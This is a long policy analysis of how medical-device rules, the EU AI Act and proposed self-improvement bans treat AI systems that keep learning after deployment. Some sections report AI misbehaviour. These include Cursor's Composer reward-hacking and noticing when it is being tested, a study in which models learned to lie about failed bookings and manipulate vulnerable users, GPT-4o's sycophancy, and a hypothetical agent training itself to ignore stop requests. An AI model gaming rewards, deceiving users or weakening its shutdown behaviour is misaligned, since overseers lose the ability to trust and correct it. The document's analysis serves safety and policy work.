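1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, with the reason for each.
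2. The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and release them.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, of the changes together, and of their effects on the rest of the device.

FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "The model will improve with experience" would not be enough.

Suppose a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level suggest an emergency. It detects 95% of real emergencies, but it also sounds many false alarms. The manufacturer wants to reduce these by retraining the model on new hospital records. Its protocol would have to cover four subjects:

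- For data, it would state which hospitals supply the records, how doctors decide afterwards whether an alarm was justified, and how the company keeps test cases apart from training cases.
- For retraining, it would state which parts of the model can change and what starts the process, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift.
- For testing, it would fix the pass marks in advance, for example fewer false alarms with no fall in the share of emergencies detected.
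- For release, it would explain whether software or staff install the new version, how hospitals find out about it, and how the company monitors it afterwards.

If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original is meant to catch gradual decline. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of emergencies, each update lowers that rate by half a percentage point, and a version passes if it loses no more than one point. Every update would pass when compared with the previous version, and after ten updates the monitor would detect 90% of emergencies. The third update would fail when compared with the original because it would be 1.5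 points worse.

The rules on test data are also stricter than normal practice in advertising. Google scores its click model on each new example just before training on it. Under the guidance, test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, so a device manufacturer probably couldn't rely on Google's method alone. The separate test set would also reveal a broken log. If records of real emergencies stopped arriving, the model would seem to improve on live data, as a click model does when its log stalls, but its score on the old, correctly labelled cases would fall sharply.

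A manufacturer probably needs a new application for a significant change that the plan doesn't cover or that doesn't follow the protocol. If it makes the change without one, it will generally be selling what the law calls an adulterated and misbranded device, and FDA can seek to have the device seized. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application.

FDA's webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), described a hypothetical imaging system that looks for cancerous lesions with the help of a drug. The system's plan allows retraining to speed up detection, provided that accuracy stays above set levels. If retraining makes processing 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, the manufacturer can release the new version and document the change. To use the system with a different dose of the drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

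FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. Its page for *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three-part plan. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the plan in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* as a way to update AI devices without a new application for each covered change.

### Does any authorised device learn in use?

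The guidance expressly includes devices updated automatically by software, which FDA calls continuous learning. The manufacturer must say how often updates will happen, from once a year or less to continuously, and whether every device will get the same update or copies will adapt separately to each hospital or patient. For automatic updates, FDA suggests "boundaries or guardrails" that limit how much the model can change.

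However, the agency says only that it "will consider" such plans, which it describes as more complex, and it urges manufacturers to talk to its reviewers before applying. At the January 2025 webinar, an official confirmed that the guidance applies to continuously learning devices, but nobody named one that FDA had authorised. The agency had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, but it is unclear from that total how many, if any, continually update their weights in use.

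Few manufacturers would do this, for practical reasons. An ad-click model usually learns within minutes whether an ad was clicked. A model that reads scans may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and patients whose scans look healthy may never have a biopsy, so missed tumours, the errors that matter most, may never enter the data. Recommenders have the same problem, because they get no click data on articles they never show.

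Testing also gets harder as updates become more frequent. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of faulty versions. A manufacturer that released four versions a year would probably not release a faulty one. But if it released one every minute, a fault that lasted an hour would produce 60 faulty versions, and about three would pass if the test results were independent. Local adaptation multiplies the work. If 500 hospitals each updated their own version weekly, the manufacturer would have 26,000 versions to test in a year.

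### Regulators that want the model frozen

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) does not allow medical devices to keep learning while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The algorithm has to be locked, so that identical inputs produce identical results.

Manufacturers can still release new versions. If they change the algorithm, they normally have to submit it for review. If they just retrain it on new data, they need a review only when its performance differs from the registered version's by a statistically significant amount. Smaller differences count as minor changes, which manufacturers can handle through their own quality systems.

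Under that test, a manufacturer that uses more test cases is more likely to need approval for the same change, even an improvement, because statistical significance depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the change. Suppose retraining raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 91%. With 1,000 test cases for each version, the difference could easily be chance, and the change would count as minor. With 10,000, the difference would be statistically significant, and the manufacturer would have to apply for approval.

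According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, which makes products more predictable but means that manufacturers with real improvements face a lengthy process before patients can benefit. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that the EU's medical-device rules have no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that change themselves after release. Any significant change to the algorithm needs a new assessment, so manufacturers may freeze their models to be safe.

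Aviation regulators have been similarly cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covered models that finish learning before approval, and did not address learning in operation. The paper did not prohibit it, but an aircraft manufacturer that wanted a component to learn in flight would have had no agreed method of showing that it was safe, which in aviation has much the same effect as a ban.

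### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system can meet the definition whether or not it keeps learning after release. A company therefore can't escape the law by freezing a model's weights, and updating them isn't enough on its own to bring a system under it.

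How a system is used matters more. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and also treats AI in some regulated products as high-risk. Providers must assess high-risk systems before release and again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

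The AI Act's exception for systems that keep learning is close to FDA's change plan and raises the same difficulty. Nobody can list an online learner's future weights in advance, so the provider can fix only the learning procedure and how far the system's performance may move. FDA's guidance explains at length how to do this, covering pass marks, separate test data and rules for failed updates, while the AI Act's exception is a single sentence.

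Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for future operations. A hiring model that learned from its own past shortlists would create this kind of feedback loop. The duty is sensible, but a provider that retrained a hiring model every few months from the same shortlists would create the same loop, and might argue that the duty didn't apply because each release was a new frozen system. The provider would then have to deal with the Act's rules on modifications and data instead.

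Companies have had little reason to test these provisions so far. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The European Commission gives spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, for which the Act adds no specific duties. Graham's filter could change its word scores after every message without anyone assessing it. Ranking ads for shoes or holidays isn't on the high-risk list either, but the list includes systems intended "to place targeted job advertisements". A company that used the same click model and optimiser to decide who sees a vacancy could face the full set of high-risk duties.

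Colorado's SB 24-205, as passed in 2024, similarly excluded spam and robocall filtering from its high-risk category unless the filter was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan.

### What each regime restricts

China restricts the updating of systems, while the FDA restricts changes it has not assessed. The AI Act and Colorado's law apply first according to how a system is used, and the AI Act also has a rule on unassessed changes to high-risk systems.

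| Regime | Main restriction | Could a model update every minute? |
|---|---|---|
| China, medical devices | Updating in use | No |
| United States, medical devices | Significant change outside an approved plan | Yes, if FDA approved a plan that allowed it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Substantial change not fixed at the first assessment | Yes, within what the provider fixed |
| EU AI Act, spam filters | None specific to the use | Yes |
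| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | Use in consequential decisions | Yes, for an ordinary spam filter |

A rule against updating is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector only has to check that the weights haven't changed. It also protects a device from poisoning and stalled logs, but the device can't adapt between releases. If a hospital buys new scanners that produce slightly different images, a frozen model may read them badly for months.

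A rule against unassessed change allows useful updates, but how well it prevents harm depends on the assessment. FDA's separate test sets can detect a monitor that has begun to miss emergencies, but they would not detect the harm in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, where the recommender changed its users' tastes. Such a recommender might look no worse than before on a fixed set of old cases, because the change was in its users. Medical devices have a milder form of this problem, since doctors may come to rely on a tool and stop checking its results.

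Rules based on use save effort by ignoring most harmless systems, but they depend on lawmakers having listed the right uses. They also classify risk by the kind of decision, so they can miss small losses that add up to a large one. A fault that overcharged advertisers by 26 cents a click would cost them $260,000 over a million clicks, yet none of the individual decisions would count as high-risk.

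### Why ads and feeds never needed approval

The law treated medicine and advertising differently long before online learning existed. Congress set up approval for medical devices in 1976, so manufacturers already needed permission when they began putting learning algorithms into their devices. Search engines and social networks had no such regulator. Microsoft was updating Bing's click model online in 2010, nine years before the FDA published even a discussion paper on adaptive devices.

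Whether FDA regulates software that keeps learning depends largely on the software's purpose. US law does not treat software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle as a medical device, so an app could learn continually from its users' heart rates to suggest better workouts without FDA authorisation. The company would need authorisation to offer the same model for detecting a dangerous heart rhythm. FDA proposed its 2019 framework only for devices that already required review before sale, which left out low-risk devices that were exempt. Neither exclusion required FDA to find that continual learning was safe.

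Lighter rules are reasonable when the stakes are low. A wrong ad wastes a little money and attention, and the company can refund the advertiser, whereas a missed heart attack can't be undone. Requiring a plan, a separate test set and a government review for every online learner would cost far more than most of these systems' errors.

This argument is strongest for a home spam filter and weakest for the feed of a large social network. No single post does much harm, but Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed moved people's political views, and such feeds reach hundreds of millions of users. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate the recommenders of the largest social platforms more strictly by putting them on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the final law left them out. The EU's Digital Services Act instead makes very large platforms assess the risks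 of their recommenders and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release.

Google's click model and Monolith went into use without prior approval because no law required it. No regulator had examined their updates and found them harmless, so the lack of an approval requirement isn't evidence that these systems are safe. Lawmakers who considered the subject later mostly decided that the uses weren't serious enough to require approval. In medicine, regulators have kept most devices locked, so hospitals have produced very little experience of continual learning under independent supervision. Nearly all the existing experience comes from companies that never had to show their results to anyone.

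## Does the record carry over to language models trained on their users' behaviour?

Companies that offer language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, usually release a new version every few months and don't change its weights in between. Engineers at the code editor Cursor have described two language models that they updated more like an ad-click system, retraining them on users' behaviour and releasing new versions several times a day.

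### Cursor Tab

The first model, Tab, suggests what a programmer might do next, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a very large record of which suggestions people accept and reject.

A simple way to use that record would be to train a separate model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, and to hide the unlikely ones. That would be a click model under another name. Cursor instead trained Tab itself by reinforcement learning. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

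$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays to show a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size. With $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with weights $w$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ for the reward, each example changes the weights as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, R\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s).$$

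A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. One acceptance cancels three rejections, so the updates balance at an acceptance rate of 25%, much as a click model's updates balance at the true click rate.

This calculation is correct on average only if the suggestions came from the current weights. After an update, the logged suggestions are from an older model, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect usable data. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Search engines update click models often because clicks change, whereas Cursor would need frequent releases for this method even if programmers' habits never changed.

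The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Most of the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted 30% of suggestions before, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%. Jain's post mentions no tests before each release, but a bad release of Tab can't do much damage, because a suggestion enters the code only when someone accepts it.

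### Composer and its reward

Cursor's second model, Composer, is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to read files, edit code and run commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released a new version as often as every five hours. They trained it on real users' behaviour because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

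Each cycle collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The engineers then run the new version through tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and release it if it hasn't become significantly worse. The post doesn't say whether a person approves each release.

In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The engineers don't report the underlying rates or the number of updates, so the gain from a single update is unknown.

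They give more detail about what went wrong. Both faults were cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

The first involved tool calls, the commands through which Composer uses its tools. The training program originally threw away any example with an invalid call. Failed attempts at hard tasks received a negative reward, which made Composer less likely to attempt them. Invalid calls received no negative reward, so they became more common on those tasks. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

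In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and it edited less often. Tab's zero reward for silence works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion can carry on typing, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug needs it to try. The engineers caught the decline in editing through monitoring and changed the reward.

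Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder to miss, because real users complain when a model cheats, whereas a simulation gives it a higher score. Their argument is plausible for faults that programmers notice quickly, but less convincing for a security hole that nobody finds for a year, because the edit that introduced it would stay in the code and count as a success.

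Reward hacking also occurs in training that doesn't involve users. Cursor reported in 2026 that Composer 2.5, a later version, had gamed artificial training tasks in unexpected ways. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from existing software, and the model being trained then has to rebuild it. A ban on live updates would therefore not eliminate reward hacking, though it would give engineers more time to look for it before release.

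### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had that extra time and still released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. It finished the rollout on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse, but OpenAI doesn't claim it was the only cause.

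OpenAI's update was batch retraining with human approval. It did well in most tests on stored questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

The rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday OpenAI was sure something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. This reduced the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If the company had been releasing versions every five hours, it would have released about 15 more by that Sunday night, probably trained on ratings of sycophantic answers.

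Even so, the fault came from the objective and the tests. The weights were frozen the whole time people were using the bad version, so freezing didn't prevent it. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to count long-term satisfaction more heavily. That remedy is also risky, because Russell's argument about recommenders applies to systems rewarded according to users' later behaviour.

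### Training on users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what might happen if a company kept training a language model on user ratings. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier worked on the simulation of recommenders and shifting tastes.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, it held conversations with users played by other language models, which rated its replies. The training program made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the new version went into the next round. There were four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

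- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
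- On political subjects, the model learned to agree with users, however extreme their views.

In these tests, all the users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy test more realistic by adding users who rewarded honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and gave them harmful replies, while treating the other 98% properly. Williams and colleagues report that this still happened when the descriptions no longer said these users were gullible.

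Harm concentrated in this way is easy to miss. With 2% of users vulnerable, a tester who read 30 random conversations would more likely than not see none with a vulnerable user. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. A comparison based on ratings would have favoured it, since the vulnerable users were happier and the rest saw little change.

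The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some cases. In the booking test, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

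Unlike the recommender in Russell's argument, these models optimised conversations of only one or two exchanges. With up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. Much of the harm came from giving users what they would reward immediately.

The study shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation. It doesn't show how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users manipulable. It also doesn't compare fast updates with slow ones. A company that ran the same training rounds once a month could get the same result more slowly.

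An ad-click model can single out vulnerable people too. If its features include browsing history, it may learn that a compulsive gambler clicks on casino ads. But it can only choose among ads that people have written, while a language model can write a new argument for each gambler.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. People often cite Tay as proof that a model that learns from the public will learn to behave badly. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked.

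It is unclear whether Tay's weights changed after its launch. In a statement quoted by Snopes (2016), Microsoft called Tay a machine-learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". But users produced many of the offensive posts by telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. MIT Technology Review (2016) described Tay as recording, cutting up and reassembling users' text, and doubted that "learning" was the right word for this. The blogger Smerity argued that many of the worst messages came from text that Tay had been trained on before its release.

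Tay is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours. It is weak evidence about online weight updates, because a frozen model that repeats whatever users type would have the same weakness.

### When continued training keeps harm small

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a theoretical reason to expect continued learning to be safe in low-stakes situations. In *Low-stakes alignment*, he defines these as situations where no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. When circumstances change, a model may do badly for a while, but it then trains on the new cases and improves. If each mistake does little harm, the mistakes made during this adjustment also do little harm in total.

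His formal version resembles the regret bound for online gradient descent. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from a given case, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a model that behaves as people want, to be at most of the order of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision is then of the order of $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the system is used. Christiano points out that the proof requires convex losses, so for neural networks he offers only an argument that something similar should hold.

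Ad auctions fit this description well. Suppose a mistake costs at most 26 cents, like the overcharge in the earlier auction, and a thousand clicks pass before the model learns from it. Ignoring a constant factor, the average loss is then at most 2.6 cents a click after 100 million clicks and 0.26 cents after 10 billion.

Spam filtering roughly meets the condition, but only because the filter isn't the sole safeguard. Most errors waste a few seconds, but one that blocks a bid for a contract or lets through a scam that empties a savings account can be very expensive. Such cases are rare, and a phone call from the client or a bank's fraud checks can catch them.

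An agent with tools may not meet it. If an agent can delete a company's database at a cost of $1 million, and the other numbers stay the same, the bound after 100 million tasks is $100,000 a task, which is too high to be useful. Updating after every task would reduce $k$ to one and the bound to $100 a task, still more than many such tasks are worth. Faster learning reduces only $k$. To reduce $\rho$, engineers have to limit the damage the agent can do, for example by keeping backups or requiring a person to confirm deletions.

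Even when mistakes do little harm, continued learning corrects them only if the feedback marks them as mistakes. Christiano also assumes that the training objective is a good one. In the therapy chats it wasn't, and each round of training made the models worse because the simulated users rewarded the errors. The bookings had a related problem, since users gave good ratings before they could discover that they had no ticket.

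Another of his conditions is that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from people. Composer's broken tool calls are a small, harmless example of a model corrupting its training, because they kept its failures out of the training data. An ad-click model influences its data by choosing which ads appear, but it can't make the training program discard a case.

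Christiano doesn't think low-stakes settings are automatically safe. He warns that thousands of small changes that people don't understand could make things worse. This is much like the worry about recommenders and political views.

### Narrow and general systems compared

| | Ad-click model or spam filter | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Outputs a score, which other software uses to rank or block items | Writes any text and uses any tool it has access to |
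| Generality | One task | Many tasks that share the same weights |
| Capability gained per update | Slightly better scores on the same task | Probably small, but can affect other tasks |
| Ease of testing | Engineers compare scores with outcomes | Tests cover a small part of what it can do |
| Reversibility | Engineers can restore the weights and make up for most losses | Engineers can restore the weights, but not always what the agent changed |

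Generality matters because an update to a general model can affect its behaviour on many tasks. In Google's click model, an example changes only the weights of the features present, so a click on a shoe ad doesn't affect a prediction about an insurance ad unless the two share features. An update to Composer can change every weight. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting consistently appeared in closely related ones, and often in quite different ones. Engineers who test only the task they trained on may therefore miss changes in the model's behaviour on other tasks.

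The capability gains Cursor reports are modest, and nothing in its posts suggests a sudden leap between versions. But a better coding agent, unlike a better click predictor, can help engineers write the software that trains its successor, which is the kind of loop the proposed bans are meant to stop.

Testing may be the largest practical difference. A click model outputs one number, the probability of a click, which can soon be compared with whether the user clicked. No similar check exists for a conversation about someone's marriage. An agent may also behave differently when tested. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in the fake one. If so, passing a fixed set of tests before release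 is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in use than of how a spam filter will.

### The case for treating them alike

Much of this comparison has nothing to do with online learning. The optimiser does nearly the same thing in both kinds of system. An agent that can delete a database is dangerous even with frozen weights, and the remedy is to restrict its access. People who want to regulate agents because of what they can do have little reason to start by restricting how often they learn.

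Freezing also delays repairs. Once Cursor's engineers had corrected the reward for broken tool calls, the next rounds of training could begin to remove the behaviour. If each new version had needed months of review, users would have encountered it for longer. Rolling back is faster, but it works only if an earlier version lacks the fault and still suits current users.

This argument is strongest for Tab. Although it is a language model, it does a narrow task, gets feedback within seconds and can't change anything without a keystroke from the user. The record of ad-click models is a fairly good guide to such a system, but a much weaker one to agents, because frequent updates leave less time for testing and a fault may do lasting damage before anyone reports it.

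The gap may widen as agents take on longer jobs. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. An agent would then take many more actions before anyone judged the result, making it harder to tell which action had been the mistake. The engineers were also exploring versions specialised for particular organisations, each of which would need its own tests, like a medical device that adapts separately to every hospital.

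## Can a ban be worded to spare these systems without losing its purpose?

A change of only a few words can alter a law's reach substantially, as Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) warns people who draft AI definitions. A drafter who wants to ban self-improving AI but not click models has at least five ways to narrow the text:

1. Exempt updates that a human-written optimiser makes on a schedule set by people.
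2. Forbid an AI system to change its code, objectives or shutdown controls, but let its weights change.
3. Apply the ban only above a threshold of computation or capability.
4. Allow updates within a pre-specified change plan that includes tests and a way to roll back.
5. Exempt named uses, in this case advertising, recommendation and spam filtering.

The table applies each wording to five systems. Three are a click model, a spam filter and the larger video recommender from the earlier arithmetic, which trains with $3\times10^{21}$ operations a day. The fourth is a coding model like Cursor's Composer, retrained every few hours on data from its users. The fifth is a hypothetical language-model agent that decides it needs practice at some task, collects examples, starts a fine-tuning job (a short round of further training) on a copy of its own weights, and switches to the result.

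A good wording would allow the first three and ban the agent. Whether to allow the coding model is a matter of judgement. People choose its rewards and run its training, so a ban meant to keep humans in control could allow it, but a ban meant to stop AI from speeding up AI development might not, because a better coding model helps engineers build its successor.

| System | 1. Human optimiser and schedule | 2. Weights may change | 3. Threshold | 4. Change plan | 5. Named uses |
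|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a plan | Allowed |
| Large video recommender | Allowed | Allowed | Compute: may be over the limit. Capability: allowed | Allowed with a plan | Allowed |
| Spam filter | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a plan | Allowed |
| Coding model | Allowed | Allowed | Compute: depends on the counting rule. Capability: may be over the limit | Allowed with a plan, but hard to test | Banned unless coding is on the list |
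| Agent that fine-tunes itself | Allowed if people set the schedule | Allowed | Compute: depends on the counting rule. Capability: banned if it is good at AI research | Depends on who controls the tests | Banned unless it does a listed job |

### An agent with a borrowed optimiser

The first wording may also exempt an agent that trains itself, because the agent can use the same human-written optimisers as ordinary online learners. Training software is freely available, and starting a training run takes a few commands. The agent would choose the examples, the reward and the settings, and the human-written program would do the arithmetic.

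The schedule condition rules out an agent that chooses when to train, but not one whose company reserves midnight to six for training and lets the agent decide what happens in those hours. A harmless filter that retrains only when it detects drift would fail the condition, because a program determines when it learns. "Human-written" is also hard to apply now that language models write software. If a coding assistant had written a few lines of a click model's optimiser, the model could lose its exemption without behaving any differently.

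The exemption would work better if it required people to fix the objective, the rule for selecting training data and the limits on each update. The data rule could be, for example, "every ad shown, labelled by whether someone clicked". The agent would not qualify because it picks its own training examples. The drawback is that the exemption would also exclude companies that let software tune some of these choices, for example by searching automatically for a good objective.

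### What the weights contain

Part of Khanna's planned bill resembles the second wording, since it would ban models that alter their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Such a rule spares online learners and covers one important kind of self-improving agent, the kind that changes its own harness (the software around the model, such as its tools). The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes such changes as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

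However, much of what such a rule is meant to protect lies in a language model's weights. This includes its tendency to stop when told, which an inspector can't lock like a line of code. If the agent fine-tuned itself on examples in which an assistant ignores a request to stop and finishes its task, it might become less likely to obey such requests, even though nobody had touched the shutdown controls. Click models don't have this problem, because engineers can switch them off from outside without relying on the model to comply.

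The wording also doesn't cover an AI system that builds a successor without altering itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which does the same in turn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this process can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, with no single program rewriting its own code.

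Drafters could close this gap by forbidding changes to "any AI system". That wording would cover a coding assistant that fixes a bug in a click model at an engineer's request, unless it applied only to changes made without human direction.

Another part of Khanna's plan avoids the definition. Common Dreams reports that it would create criminal penalties for developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems. An advertising company could comply and still update its click model every minute.

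### Counting computation

The larger recommender would pass the $10^{23}$-operation post-training cap in MIRI's draft treaty in its fifth week. The agent might never pass it. One round of training on 10 million tokens takes about $6\times10^{18}$ operations if the agent's model uses 100 billion weights for each token. Even if the cap counted all rounds together, the agent would take about 46 years to reach it at one round a day. The treaty's separate limits on research might stop the agent from inventing better training methods, but they might not stop it from applying a known method to new data.

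A rule that counts the original training gives almost the opposite result. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause all fine-tuning of systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. If the agent or the coding model started from a system that large, the pause would cover even a tiny update. The larger recommender would need nine years of continuous learning to reach that threshold. For these systems, a threshold on a model's total training is much closer to the drafters' purpose than a cap on new training.

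No fixed threshold would work for long, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model as capable as one that takes $10^{25}$ operations today would need only about $1.2\times10^{23}$. Lowering the threshold to match would bring the larger recommender under the ban after 41 days of training, although its capabilities would be no more dangerous than before.

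### Measuring capability

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. That objection is weaker for a model already in service, because inspectors can test the current version before the next small update, although an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The capability a ban names matters as much as the test for it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. A narrower test could borrow from Whitesides's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which concerns a system's ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" AI. That wording would exclude recommenders of any size. But "facilitate"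 is broad enough to include many coding assistants, so a ban would need a stricter verb than a monitoring law does.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, with safe harbours for more limited systems. A click model isn't general enough to face that liability. Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computation used to run AI, which could affect a large recommender even if its weights never changed.

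*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a ban's threshold has to come before the harm. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) If a ban covers only AI that leads to human extinction, nobody will be left to enforce it once a violation is certain. The post recommends defining banned precursors as precisely as nuclear agreements do, with amounts such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Its illustrative precursors for AI are autonomous replication, scalable acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

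Online weight updates would be a poor addition to that list because harmless products such as phone keyboards and thermostats can make them, whereas hardly any harmless product contains 8 kg of plutonium.

### What a change plan must keep fixed

Under the fourth wording, the operator of a click model would fix its update rule, data source and automatic cut-offs in advance. The maker of a home spam filter could file a single plan covering all copies. The coding model and the agent are the difficult cases.

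Cursor's release tests and medical regulators' rules both guard mainly against a product getting worse. People who propose self-improvement bans fear that an AI will get much better, particularly at AI research, so their plan would need an upper limit on performance as well as a lower one.

Suppose each release of a model could complete research tasks 0.1% longer than the previous release could. No ordinary test would detect so small a change. But a company that released a version every five hours would make 1,752 releases a year, and the maximum task length would grow nearly sixfold. Limiting task length to 20% above the original version's, the counterpart of the FDA's check for gradual decline, would stop the process after 38 days.

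Whether the agent complies depends on what it can change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates updates that persist into later use from changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates, and calls only the latter "recursive development". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar distinction, based on whether a retained change affects how the next improvement is produced. It recommends testing on held-out cases, checking for lost abilities, keeping versions separate, and being able to roll back changes.

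A plan could allow changes to weights but forbid the system from changing its tests, its training procedure or the conditions for release. An agent that wrote its own tests would violate the plan. An agent that only chose its own training examples would be harder to judge, because each round of training could make it better at choosing the next set.

Even this distinction, if read literally, could cover a click model, because the model's predictions affect the data it later learns from. The ban would have to say that influencing data through ordinary service doesn't count. Kuaishou's TAGR would still be debatable because its reward model also changes, though that model learns from real users, whom the system can't modify.

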